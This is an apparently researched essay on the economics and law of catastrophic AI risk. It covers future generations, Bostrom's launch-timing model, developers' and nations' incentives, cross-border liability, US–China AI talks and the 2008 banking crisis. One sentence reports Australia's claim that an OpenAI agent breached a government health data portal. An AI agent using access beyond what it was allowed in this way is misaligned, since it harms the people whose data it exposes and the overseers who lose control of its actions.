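Beckstead's *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk* says that the importance of preventing extinction depends first on whether it matters that people exist in the future. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. A couple who decide not to have a child don't wrong the child they might have had. By the same reasoning, extinction would wrong the eight billion people it killed, but not the people it prevented from being born.

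Parfit's non-identity problem makes it hard to explain how a policy can harm people in the distant future. Any large change in energy policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after two centuries entirely different people will have been born. If a country chooses cheap coal and leaves its descendants a ruined climate, those descendants would not have existed under the cleaner policy. As long as their lives are worth living, a strict person-affecting view implies that the country harmed none of them, which most people find hard to accept.

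A strict view also has trouble with the case of a gas that would painlessly make everyone infertile. It counts only the effects on people already alive, such as their grief at having no children and the misery of growing old with no younger people to look after them. But those effects would be very large. Many people want their families, countries and work to outlast them, so respecting the wishes of the living means giving the future some weight, even if unborn people have no claims of their own.

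Another doubt is whether future lives will be good. If they have a 60 percent chance of being good and a 40 percent chance of being equally bad, the expected value of the future is a fifth of what it would be if they were certain to be good. If they were more likely to be bad than good, a longer future would be worse than a shorter one. Bostrom partly accepts this, since he also counts some futures that humanity survives as catastrophes, such as one in which machines without consciousness replace people. He argues that we should keep our options open, which extinction would prevent, because later generations may judge such questions better than we can.

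Very large numbers of future lives can also outweigh every other concern. With 10^16 lives at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point saves 100 million lives on average. A government that took this literally would let a million people die for a reduction in risk too small to measure. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom recalls writing in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about policymakers using Bostrom's calculation this way. Bostrom calls the priority he gives to existential risk a rule of thumb, and says philosophers have not settled how to treat extremely small chances.

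Estimates of how many future lives are at stake may also be too high. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, David Thorstad argues that researchers have inflated the value of reducing existential risk. He starts with Bostrom's figure, which requires humanity to survive for a billion years. If each century carried a 20 percent risk of extinction, humanity would last five centuries on average, long enough for about 5 billion lives at Bostrom's population of one billion.

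*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if an AI catastrophe is less likely than many advocates for future generations believe, then poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes. But the argument for caution about AI doesn't have to combine a tiny probability with an astronomical number of future lives, because Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent and the Metaculus forecasters' 3 percent are already large enough to matter.

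### Bostrom's case for people alive now

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves future generations out of his analysis. He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, if they care only about how long and how well they live. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because 170,000 people already die every day.

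Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. A safe superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to about 1,400 more years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk of extinction, p, below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

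The limit falls once people can wait for safety research. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 percent), m₁ is the rate with it (1/1,400, or 0.07 percent) and r is the speed at which research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and people should launch once the risk is down to 18.6 percent. After that, another year's delay would cost more life through ordinary deaths than it would save through greater safety.

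*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times for the same rate of progress:

| Risk if launched today | No discounting | 3 percent discount rate | 3 percent, and life afterwards twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | none | none | none |
| 20 percent | 8 months | 2.6 years | none |
| 50 percent | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80 percent | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |

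Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the extra years of life are far in the future. In a more detailed version, safety research goes fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so the best plan is often to finish the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

The basic model probably makes people too impatient because it assumes that 2.5 percent of them die each year. That would be 200 million deaths a year, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day come to only 62 million, or about 0.8 percent. Most people now alive are not close to dying, so fewer of them would die during a short delay than the model implies. With the actual death rate, launching is best under the same formula once the risk has fallen to about 6 percent, although this limit would rise as today's population aged. If the risk started at 20 percent, the wait would be several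 years instead of eight months.

Including future generations makes the best wait much longer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against the risk that something else destroys humanity during the delay. As Bostrom summarises the result, it is best to launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to that background risk. Assume that the background risk is the Stern Review's 0.1 percent a year, and that a safe launch leads to a future so long that the years before launch hardly count. If the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years, by which time the risk would be 0.9 percent. Ordinary deaths do not affect this result, because new people replace those who die. Binder finds that even selfish people who want to survive should accept more risk than humanity as a whole should,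 though he was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be worth taking for humanity.

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper ignores what living people want for future generations and does not address consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He suspects the public would reject the gamble, and Noetel's survey supports this, since half of the Australians in it refused even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe.

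*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a reply to readers, its author says he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, and that it may be one part of a fuller view. The paper's results still matter for the externality argument because they show that people who care only about their own lives could rationally accept a large risk to everyone who might come after them.

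### What future people add to the externality

The argument that developers take too much risk holds even without counting future people. Jones gives them no weight in his case for heavy spending on AI safety. Counting them widens the gap between private and social incentives. Future people add to L, the loss from a catastrophe. They may also add to B, the benefit of success, if safe AI would improve their lives or protect them from other dangers. The social threshold could therefore rise or fall, but society's gain from reducing the risk depends on B + L and so rises in both cases, while the developer's gain stays the same.

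Liability cannot make a developer bear the cost to future generations, even if the developer has unlimited money. Suppose courts somehow survived and made it pay in full for the deaths of all eight billion people alive. At the Stern Review's discount rate, future lives count as another 10 billion, so the damages would cover about 44 percent of the lives lost. With no discounting, they would cover less than a millionth.

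## Whether the benefits AI brings to others cancel the risk it imposes

Economists usually worry that companies innovate too little. A company that invents something useful pays for all the research, while its customers and competitors get most of the benefit. If AI developers keep only a small part of the value they create, the benefits they leave out of their decisions may outweigh the harm they leave out, and they may be releasing AI too slowly.

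### How much innovators keep

William Nordhaus estimated the share of the gains from innovation that goes to innovators in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). Schumpeterian profits are the profits from innovation that exceed the ordinary return on a company's capital. Nordhaus compared profits with productivity growth in American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He concluded that innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the gains and that most of the rest went to consumers.

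On his estimates, a company that finds a way to save $100 million a year keeps 7 percent of the saving, or $7 million, in the first year. Its extra profit then shrinks by about 20 percent a year as competitors catch up. If the saving lasts forever, the company's share of the total is 2.2 percent at a discount rate of about 9 percent a year. At a 3 percent rate it would be 0.9 percent, because the later years, when customers get almost all of the saving, would count for more.

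The economist Don Boudreaux, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004), restated Nordhaus's estimate as society paying $2.20 for every $100 of welfare it gets from innovation. According to the post, the hope of fame partly compensates innovators for the value they don't capture. Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century of mostly ordinary innovations, so a few companies selling a very unusual product could keep a much larger or smaller share.

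Nordhaus used his estimate to question the price of internet shares. The value of "new economy" companies rose by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that in his example, such a rise would require productivity growth in the sector to triple and the companies to keep 90 percent of the gains.

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic, which was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Profits worth that much would require total gains of $59 trillion if Anthropic keeps 2.2 percent of them, but only $1.4 trillion if it keeps 90 percent. So anyone who thinks the share price is right and that developers keep very little of the gains must expect enormous benefits for everyone else.

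### What users gain from AI today

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The average user would have wanted $124.50, which comes to $172 billion a year in consumer surplus (the value people get beyond what they pay) across 115 million users. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion by July, even though the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

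Developers' worldwide revenue from consumers was about $14.2 billion in 2025. Even if Americans had paid all of it, developers would have received less than 8 percent of the combined total of consumer surplus and revenue. For 2024, Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) estimated $97 billion of consumer surplus, compared with $7 billion of American revenue.

Developers keep less than their revenue because they pay for computing and staff. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile* (2026). In the first half of 2026, its operating profit was 10 percent of revenue, excluding employees' stock awards and some other costs. A 10 percent margin on $14.2 billion would be $1.4 billion, or 0.8 percent of the total gain.

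These figures are rough, partly because the survey's offers were hypothetical. The true average could be higher, since 12 percent of users refused even $500. The estimates also leave out business customers. Anthropic alone has 11,900 that each bring in more than $100,000 a year, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

The gains are also very uneven. Half of the users would have given up the tools for about $11 a month. At a value of a statistical life of $10 million, $11 a month would compensate someone for an extra risk of death of about 1 in 73,000 a year, and the average of $124.50 a month for about 1 in 6,700. The Metaculus forecasters' estimate of the risk from AI works out to about 1 in 2,500 a year. Today's chatbots would not be worth that risk even to someone who valued them at the average, but the forecasters were thinking of more powerful systems, which could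 also bring much larger benefits.

### Comparing the share of the gain with the share of the loss

Whether unpaid benefits outweigh unpaid harms depends on two numbers. Let s be the developer's share of society's gain from success, and b its share of society's loss from a catastrophe. In the earlier notation, G = s × B and K = b × L. The developer gains on average from deployment if

p / (1 − p) < (s / b) × (B / L)

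and society gains if

p / (1 − p) < B / L

The left side is the odds of catastrophe, so a 20 percent risk means odds of 1 to 4. The developer accepts odds s/b times as high as society would, so it takes too much risk if s is larger than b and too little if s is smaller.

The table applies this to a developer that has $1 trillion at stake and captures Nordhaus's 2.2 percent. The first disaster costs as much as COVID-19 cost the United States, and success would be worth $4 trillion. The second disaster kills all Americans, and society's threshold is the 4.9 percent that Jones calculated for much faster growth.

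| | $16 trillion disaster | Death of all Americans ($3,400 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's share of the loss (b) | 6.25 percent | 0.03 percent |
| Odds accepted, compared with society's | 0.35 times | 75 times |
| Society's threshold | 20 percent | 4.9 percent |
| Developer's threshold | 8 percent | 79 percent |

The objection is right in the first case, where the developer would hold back a system with a 10 percent risk although society would gain from its release. In the second case, the developer would accept far too much risk. The $3,400 trillion figure understates the loss when the risk is large, so the true gap would be wider than the table shows.

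With these inputs, the developer switches from too cautious to too reckless when the disaster costs more than $45 trillion, equivalent to about 4.5 million American deaths. The first result depends heavily on the developer's share of the gain. If that share were 7 percent instead of 2.2 percent, the developer would take slightly too much risk even with a $16 trillion disaster. The second result would hold unless the share were below 0.03 percent.

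A real system might cause either kind of disaster. If 99 out of 100 possible disasters cost $16 trillion and the other one killed everyone in the country, the average loss would be about $50 trillion. The developer would then bear 2 percent of that loss, slightly less than its share of the gain. A 1 percent chance that a disaster is this deadly is therefore enough to reverse the objection.

Like the threshold formulas, the calculation counts only the developer's own average gains and losses and ignores rivals. Its 2.2 percent figure comes from the history of the whole economy, because nobody knows what share AI developers will keep in the long run.

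### Why safety spending still falls short

A developer that is too cautious about releasing AI can still spend too little on making it safe. In the $16 trillion case, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth $200 billion to society. The developer would pay the whole cost of that cut but receive only $10.9 billion of its value, made up of 2.2 percent of the benefit preserved and 6.25 percent of the loss avoided. It would therefore turn down a $50 billion safety programme that achieved the cut.

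This shortfall remains whether s is larger or smaller than b. A developer that keeps more of the gain has somewhat more reason to avoid failure, but it would spend the right amount only if it kept the whole gain and bore the whole loss.

Changing the developer's liability cannot correct both decisions. In the same example, a government could reduce what the developer stands to lose from $1 trillion to $352 billion, which would lower b to 2.2 percent. The developer would then accept the same risks as society, but cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth only $4.4 billion to it. If the government instead made the developer liable for the full $16 trillion, the same cut would be worth $161 billion to the developer, close to its value to society. But the developer would refuse to release any system with a risk above 0.5 percent, however useful.

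The two distortions are separate and need separate policies, a charge for the risk and a reward for the benefit. The reward could be a prize or a subsidy, but it would have to depend on how useful the system turned out to be, because a payment for every release would also encourage dangerous ones.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, cites AI's benefits to others as a reason to limit liability so that developers can afford insurance. He argues that a limit far above $200 billion would make companies do less without making them more careful. That would be true if companies facing a $200 billion limit had already taken every effective precaution, but Trout does not show that they would have. If useful precautions remain, a lower limit encourages deployment but reduces safety.

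### How competition changes the developer's share

Competition normally lowers the share of a product's benefits that innovators keep, because rivals copy the product and cut its price. The Stanford survey found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI, and people who used several tools did not value it significantly more than people who used one. This suggests the tools are close substitutes. The Paypers reports that OpenAI has cut prices for its cheaper models and told investors that further cuts were possible.

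Tully reports that Anthropic's revenue for each dollar it spent on computing rose from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025 to $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. The company is therefore keeping more of its revenue after computing costs, but its share of the value it creates could still have fallen if its users' gains grew faster than its profits.

The industry's average share can also mislead when the decision is about one release. Suppose a new model earns its developer $10 billion, of which $9 billion is profit taken from rivals. The industry gains $1 billion. If customers gain another $3 billion from a slightly better product, society gains $4 billion. The developer's gain is two and a half times society's, so s is 250 percent. Since b cannot exceed 100 percent, the developer would accept too much risk however small the possible disaster.

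Customers seem willing to switch. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 partly because people disliked some of its models and OpenAI's new one was impressive. Nordhaus's low share therefore supports the objection best when a developer finds a new use for AI, such as a treatment nobody else was close to finding. It supports the objection much less when a developer releases a near copy of a rival's model a few weeks early. A near copy may also add less risk, if the rival's model could cause the same disaster.

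### The cost of delay

The most serious benefit that developers may leave out is the lives AI could save. About 62 million people die each year. If AI halved the death rate as soon as developers deployed it, each year of delay would cost 31 million lives. Extinction would kill eight billion, so a year's delay would save more lives than it cost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. (Jones's figure of about 0.7 points also counts faster growth in incomes.)

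That limit would be lower if most of the people saved were old and gained only a few years. It would also be lower if new drugs still needed years of trials, since delaying an AI system's release by a year might then delay a treatment by much less than a year. But Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst-off, who include the sick and dying, shortens the time it is worth waiting.

A developer that waits does not compensate the patients who die in the meantime, so delay, like a catastrophe, does harm that falls on outsiders. But B, the benefit to everyone, already includes these lives, so adding them as a separate argument for speed would count them twice.

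Many safety measures cost money but add little delay. A developer can pay for better security or more testing staff while it builds a system, without making patients wait longer. It could also give medical researchers access before the general public, which would bring forward some of the benefit without all of the risk.

Large expected benefits do not by themselves justify adopting AI quickly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2023) models a society that adopts a new technology across several industries while learning how dangerous it is. In the model, the best plan is to start slowly and speed up. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Such a relationship is plausible for AI, since a system that can design a cure may also be able to design a pathogen.

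## Why national governments also undercount the risk

Even if the American government made its developers weigh every gain and loss to Americans as their own, they would still ignore most of the people at risk. Only about 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States, so if an AI system killed everyone, about 96 percent of the dead would be people the American government does not answer to. But most of the profits, and the taxes on them, would go to Americans, because most frontier developers are American.

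### How a country's threshold differs from the world's

The odds formula for a developer also works for a country. Let u be the country's share of the world's gain from success, and v its share of the world's loss from a catastrophe. A government that counts only its own citizens gains on average from allowing deployment if

p / (1 − p) < (u / v) × (B / L)

where B and L are the benefit and the loss to the whole world. The national threshold equals the global one only if u and v are equal. If u is larger than v, the government allows too much risk, and if u is smaller, it allows too little.

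For extinction, v is 4 percent for the United States if every life counts equally. The US share of the gain depends on how much developers keep. Under the table's assumptions, all of the developers' profits go to Americans, as dividends or taxes, and the rest of the gain is spread evenly over the world's population. The world's threshold in the table is 4.9 percent, Jones's figure for much faster growth.

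| Share of the gain that developers keep | America's share of the gain | America's threshold | Other countries' threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 percent | 6.1 percent | 7.3 percent | 4.8 percent |
| 20 percent | 23.2 percent | 23.0 percent | 4.0 percent |
| 50 percent | 52.0 percent | 40.1 percent | 2.5 percent |

Americans and foreigners nearly agree about how much risk to take if developers keep only 2.2 percent of the gain, as Nordhaus estimated, but they disagree sharply if profits make up a large part of it. The table probably overstates the effect of profits, because foreigners own some shares in American companies and extra money does less for people who are already rich. But it leaves out the military and political power that a lead in AI might bring.

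A disaster that most people survive could reverse the result. For example, an attack that took down the internet would do the most damage in rich countries. If losses were proportional to income, the United States would bear about 26 percent of them. With developers keeping 20 percent of the gain, the country's share of the loss would be slightly larger than its share of the gain, so its government would be a little too cautious from the world's point of view.

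The government spends too little on safety in either case, because it pays the whole cost and foreigners get much of the benefit. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, of which only about 3.4 million are American.

### Whether a large country has reason enough to act alone

One reply is that 3.4 million lives are enough to justify action. Jones counts only Americans in arguing for spending several percent of GDP on AI safety, and Shulman and Thornley do the same in their cost-benefit test. If they are right, the United States could justify spending far more than it does now without giving any weight to foreigners.

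The reply is strong for a country as big and rich as the United States. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion to Americans, so a $1 trillion safety programme is worthwhile for them if it cuts the risk by at least 0.03 points. For the world as a whole, the threshold is about 0.008 points, assuming that the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income. A self-interested American government would therefore wrongly reject a $1 trillion programme only if it cut the risk by an amount between those two thresholds. The reply is much weaker for a country of five million people, because only one in 1,600 of the lives it saved would be those of its own citizens.

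But the reply applies better to spending on safety than to holding back deployment. A safety technique protects Americans whatever other countries do. If the United States stopped deploying new systems, it would remove only the risk from American systems and might give up its lead.

Each country also gains from the other's caution. When China makes its systems safer, Americans become safer without giving anything up, so each government would prefer that the other hold back. Fear of falling behind raises the risk that each will accept, much as in a race between companies. Suppose a country counts extinction as a loss of 100 and the benefits of its own AI as a gain of 5. It would stop developing AI if the risk of extinction from its systems were above 5/105, or 4.8 percent. Now suppose that stopping alone would let a rival dominate it, which it counts as a loss of 10. Compared with stopping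 alone, success is then 15 better and extinction only 90 worse, so it would stop only if the risk were above 15/105, or 14.3 percent. If both countries stopped together, neither would fall behind, and the threshold for each would return to 4.8 percent.

### Asteroids and smallpox

Global public goods benefit every country, including those that did not help pay for them. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett classifies these goods by whose efforts determine the result. One country can supply some of them alone. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, the United States would have every reason to try to deflect it, even if no other country contributed. Other goods depend on the least careful country. Smallpox could spread again from any place that still had it, so the eradication campaign had to succeed everywhere. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

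Research into making AI safe resembles deflecting an asteroid, because one country can pay for it and publish the results. Getting every developer to use the results is more like eradicating smallpox, which has to succeed in every country. Suppose five countries deploy powerful systems. Four of them each run a 0.1 percent risk of causing a global catastrophe, and the fifth runs a 10 percent risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 10.4 percent. Eliminating the risk in all four careful countries would lower that only to 10 percent, while making the fifth as careful as the others would lower it to 0.5 percent.

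The comparison with smallpox is too optimistic in one way. No country wanted to keep the disease, so the last countries to have it needed help more than persuasion. But a country that deploys AI while others hold back might gain customers and power. Barrett discusses such problems separately, as cases of mutual restraint like bans on nuclear testing, where each country may be tempted to break the agreement even if all the others keep it.

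Only a few countries can currently train frontier models, which makes an agreement easier to reach. It also lets the United States slow its main rival, China, without an agreement, by restricting sales of advanced chips. In November 2026, the United States imposed new limits on China's access to these chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing from rented data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. The United States is now scrutinising both routes.

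Chip limits can reduce what a careless rival is able to build, but they don't make the rival more careful or reduce the risks from American systems. They may also make cooperation harder. China's commerce ministry said the new limits violated understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures.

### What the law says about harm across borders

If countries had to pay for the damage they caused abroad, foreign losses would become a cost to their own taxpayers. International law has moved slightly toward requiring such payment.

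In the 1920s and 1930s, a smelter at Trail in British Columbia sent sulphur fumes into Washington State, where they damaged crops and trees. Canada and the United States set up a tribunal, which awarded the United States $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 it ruled that no state has the right to let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. Lawyers have since drawn a broader no-harm rule from this and later cases, under which a state must take reasonable care to prevent significant harm to other countries.

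The no-harm rule works like negligence for governments. A government that had supervised its developers properly would owe nothing, however bad the disaster. No court has decided what proper supervision of AI involves. The Trail tribunal could rule only because Canada had agreed to take part. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, also needs the consent of the states involved, and neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction in general.

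The 1972 space liability convention is much stricter. If a space object causes damage on the ground, the state that launched it must pay, even if nobody was careless. The convention sets no limit on the amount, and it covers private launches. This gives governments a financial reason to control their launch companies, and the United States requires its launch companies to hold a licence and carry insurance.

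Canada used the convention after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, scattered radioactive debris over the Northwest Territories in 1978. The search and clean-up cost nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. Even under a strict rule, with no doubt about whose satellite it was, Canada recovered less than a quarter of its costs. An AI disaster might be much harder to trace to its source.

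### What an AI treaty could take from nuclear power

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks for a model in the conventions on nuclear accidents signed in Paris in 1960 and in Vienna in 1963. The conventions make the operator of a nuclear plant liable whether or not it was at fault and channel all claims to it, so victims don't have to work out which supplier made the mistake. Claims go to courts in the country where the accident happened. Under the Paris Convention, at least €700 million comes from the operator's insurance, €500 million from its own state and €300 million from the member states together.

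The total of €1.5 billion is about one ten-thousandth of the $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States. It would help victims of a moderate accident but do almost nothing to make anyone bear the cost of a catastrophe. Membership is also incomplete. The Soviet Union belonged to neither convention in 1986 and paid other countries nothing for the fallout from Chernobyl. Tran notes that China still belongs to neither.

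Channelling would also be harder for AI. The operator of a nuclear plant is usually a large company or a state, but the company that deploys an AI system may be a start-up using someone else's model. Tran imagines a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from Meta. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients may be able to sue the local company, but Meta's legal responsibility is unsettled. Sending every claim to the local company would leave victims with the party least able to pay and would give Meta no reason to make its model safer. For catastrophic harm, channelling claims to the frontier developer would make more sense, because it has more money and more control over what the model can do.

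(Tran writes that the Paris Convention does not excuse operators even for accidents caused by war. In fact, Article 9 does excuse them. An AI treaty with the same exception would leave out attacks by one state on another.)

Tran also considers the no-fault scheme that the World Health Organization and its partners set up for people injured by COVID-19 vaccines. It paid victims without requiring them to sue, including in countries whose courts barely functioned. Governments had a clear reason to support it because vaccination protects the public. An AI fund paid for by governments would be harder to justify, since developers would keep the profits while taxpayers covered the losses. Countries would also argue about who should contribute, as they did over the nuclear conventions, when states with little or no nuclear power questioned why they should pay for larger and riskier industries elsewhere.

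Tran does not propose a specific treaty and expects rivalry between the United States and China to obstruct one. Each country has reason to resist paying for harm abroad if the other might not pay.

### Who could sue after a disaster that began abroad

No AI treaty resembles the space or nuclear conventions, so victims would have to rely on ordinary courts. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If the agent had done serious damage, victims there could have tried suing OpenAI in Australia or in California, where it is headquartered.

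An American judge can dismiss such a case if a foreign court seems better placed to hear it. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, India sued the plant's American parent company, Union Carbide, in New York. In 1986 the judge dismissed the case so that it could be heard in India. India had sought more than $3 billion and settled for $470 million in 1989. An AI developer might have more trouble getting a case dismissed, because it would have built the system in the United States, whereas Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary ran the plant.

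Americans would find it harder to recover money from China. A Chinese company might have few assets in the United States, and Chinese courts have enforced few American judgments. The Chinese government is generally immune from lawsuits in American courts. When Missouri sued it over COVID-19, the courts dismissed the claims that China had let the virus spread but allowed a claim that it had hoarded protective equipment. In 2025 a judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion. China took no part in the case and rejected the judgment.

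### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November.

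An incident channel could limit the damage from an incident, but each government needs to know about the incident before it can warn the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

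US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China would also share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods could support mutual restraint more than the channel could, because neither country can rely on the other's caution without some way to measure it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on preventing AI risks, while Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included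 this. ("SI", for super intelligence, is Trump's preferred name for AI.)

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue. News coverage up to 4 December does not appear to report that the meeting took place, though the governments could have met without publicity. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the American and Chinese governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Common rules would address the fear of falling behind, since neither country's developers could gain by skipping the required precautions. But the rules could still be too lax for everyone else. Americans and Chinese make up about 22 percent of the world's population, so even if each government valued the other's citizens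 as highly as its own, the agreement would not account for the risk to the other 78 percent.

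## Bad incentives or mistaken beliefs: what the 2008 banking crisis shows

Before 2008, bankers could cause far more damage than they could pay for, much as AI developers can now. They may have taken risks they knew were dangerous because other people would bear most of the loss, or they may not have seen the danger. Either explanation could also apply to AI developers, but researchers have far better data on bankers.

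### How banks passed their losses to others

The banks borrowed heavily. At the end of 2007 the investment bank Lehman Brothers held about $31 of assets for every $1 of its shareholders' money. At that ratio, a 1 percent rise in the value of the assets increases the shareholders' stake by 31 percent, and a fall of just over 3 percent wipes it out.

Executives' pay depended on short-term profits. Bear Stearns, another investment bank, justified its executives' bonuses for 2006 by citing record earnings and a 37 percent rise in its share price (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010, *The Wages of Failure*). Lehman, which went bankrupt in September 2008, justified its bonuses for 2007 partly by citing its "strong risk controls".

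Many lenders expected the government to rescue any bank whose failure would endanger the others, so they kept lending cheaply as the risk grew, when charging more might have restrained the banks. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will cover the loss. The banks paid nothing for this unwritten guarantee, which the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2014 was worth between $15 billion and $70 billion to large American banks in 2011–12.

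In March 2008 the Federal Reserve lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, whose lenders got their money back. The government let Lehman fail in September, but rescued the insurer AIG a day later. Taxpayers took on risks that private lenders had accepted, and about 8.7 million Americans lost their jobs. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimate that the crisis cost the United States $6 trillion to $14 trillion in lost output, or $50,000 to $120,000 per household.

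If a crisis like this happened once every 50 years, its average cost would be $120 billion to $280 billion a year, well above the IMF's estimate of the subsidy. Charging banks the full value of the guarantee would therefore have made them pay for only part of the harm. The guarantee covers banks' lenders, and most of the people who lost jobs were not lenders.

All this shows that the banks had an incentive to take too much risk, but not that they took it for that reason. Joseph Cassano, who ran AIG's business of insuring mortgage securities, may have been sincere when he told investors in August 2007 that he could not see any realistic scenario in which AIG would lose a dollar on those deals.

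### What executives took out before the collapse

After the crash, many commentators argued that bad incentives could not have caused it, because the executives had lost fortunes themselves. James Cayne, the chief executive of Bear Stearns until January 2008, owned shares worth $963 million at their peak and received $61 million for them. Richard Fuld of Lehman lost about $931 million, also measured from the peak.

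Bebchuk and colleagues checked this argument by adding up the money, excluding salaries, that each bank's top five executives had taken out since 2000. They used the banks' filings with the US securities regulator.

| Millions of 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from selling shares | 1,106 | 850 |
| Value of what they still held after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
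| Total | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | 798 | 601 |
| Gain over the period | 664 | 413 |

Both executive teams made large net gains, while shareholders who kept their shares from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money. Neither bank reclaimed any bonuses when the profits behind them disappeared. The executives had to hold their share awards for five years, but most had served long enough that they could sell an older award every year.

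Cayne fits this account less well than the others. He kept twice as many shares as he sold and finished only about $28 million ahead, so nearly all of the Bear Stearns team's gain went to his four colleagues. Fuld finished about $222 million ahead.

These figures refute the claim that the executives lost everything. Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledge that the figures do not show that pay caused the risk-taking. An executive who saw no danger would have taken the same bonuses and sold some of the same shares. The study also covers only two banks, both of which failed, and does not show what the executives would have earned by running safer ones.

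### Whether chief executives with more at stake ran safer banks

If executives gambled because they had too little to lose, banks whose chief executives had more to lose should have done better in the crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested this on 95 American banks. They measured how much each chief executive stood to gain, as of the end of 2006, from a 1 percent rise in the bank's share price. The median gain was about $500,000. They compared each executive's figure with the bank's results up to the end of 2008.

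Banks did worse when their chief executives had larger stakes in them. A stake nearly five times as large (one standard deviation on the study's scale) went with share returns that were 9.6 percentage points lower and a return on equity that was 10.5 points lower. The result for share returns held when Fahlenbrach and Stulz left out the investment banks, so Bear Stearns and Lehman do not explain it. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that banks that paid their chief executives more in stock options did worse, and the apparent effect of cash bonuses disappeared once they accounted for differences between the banks.

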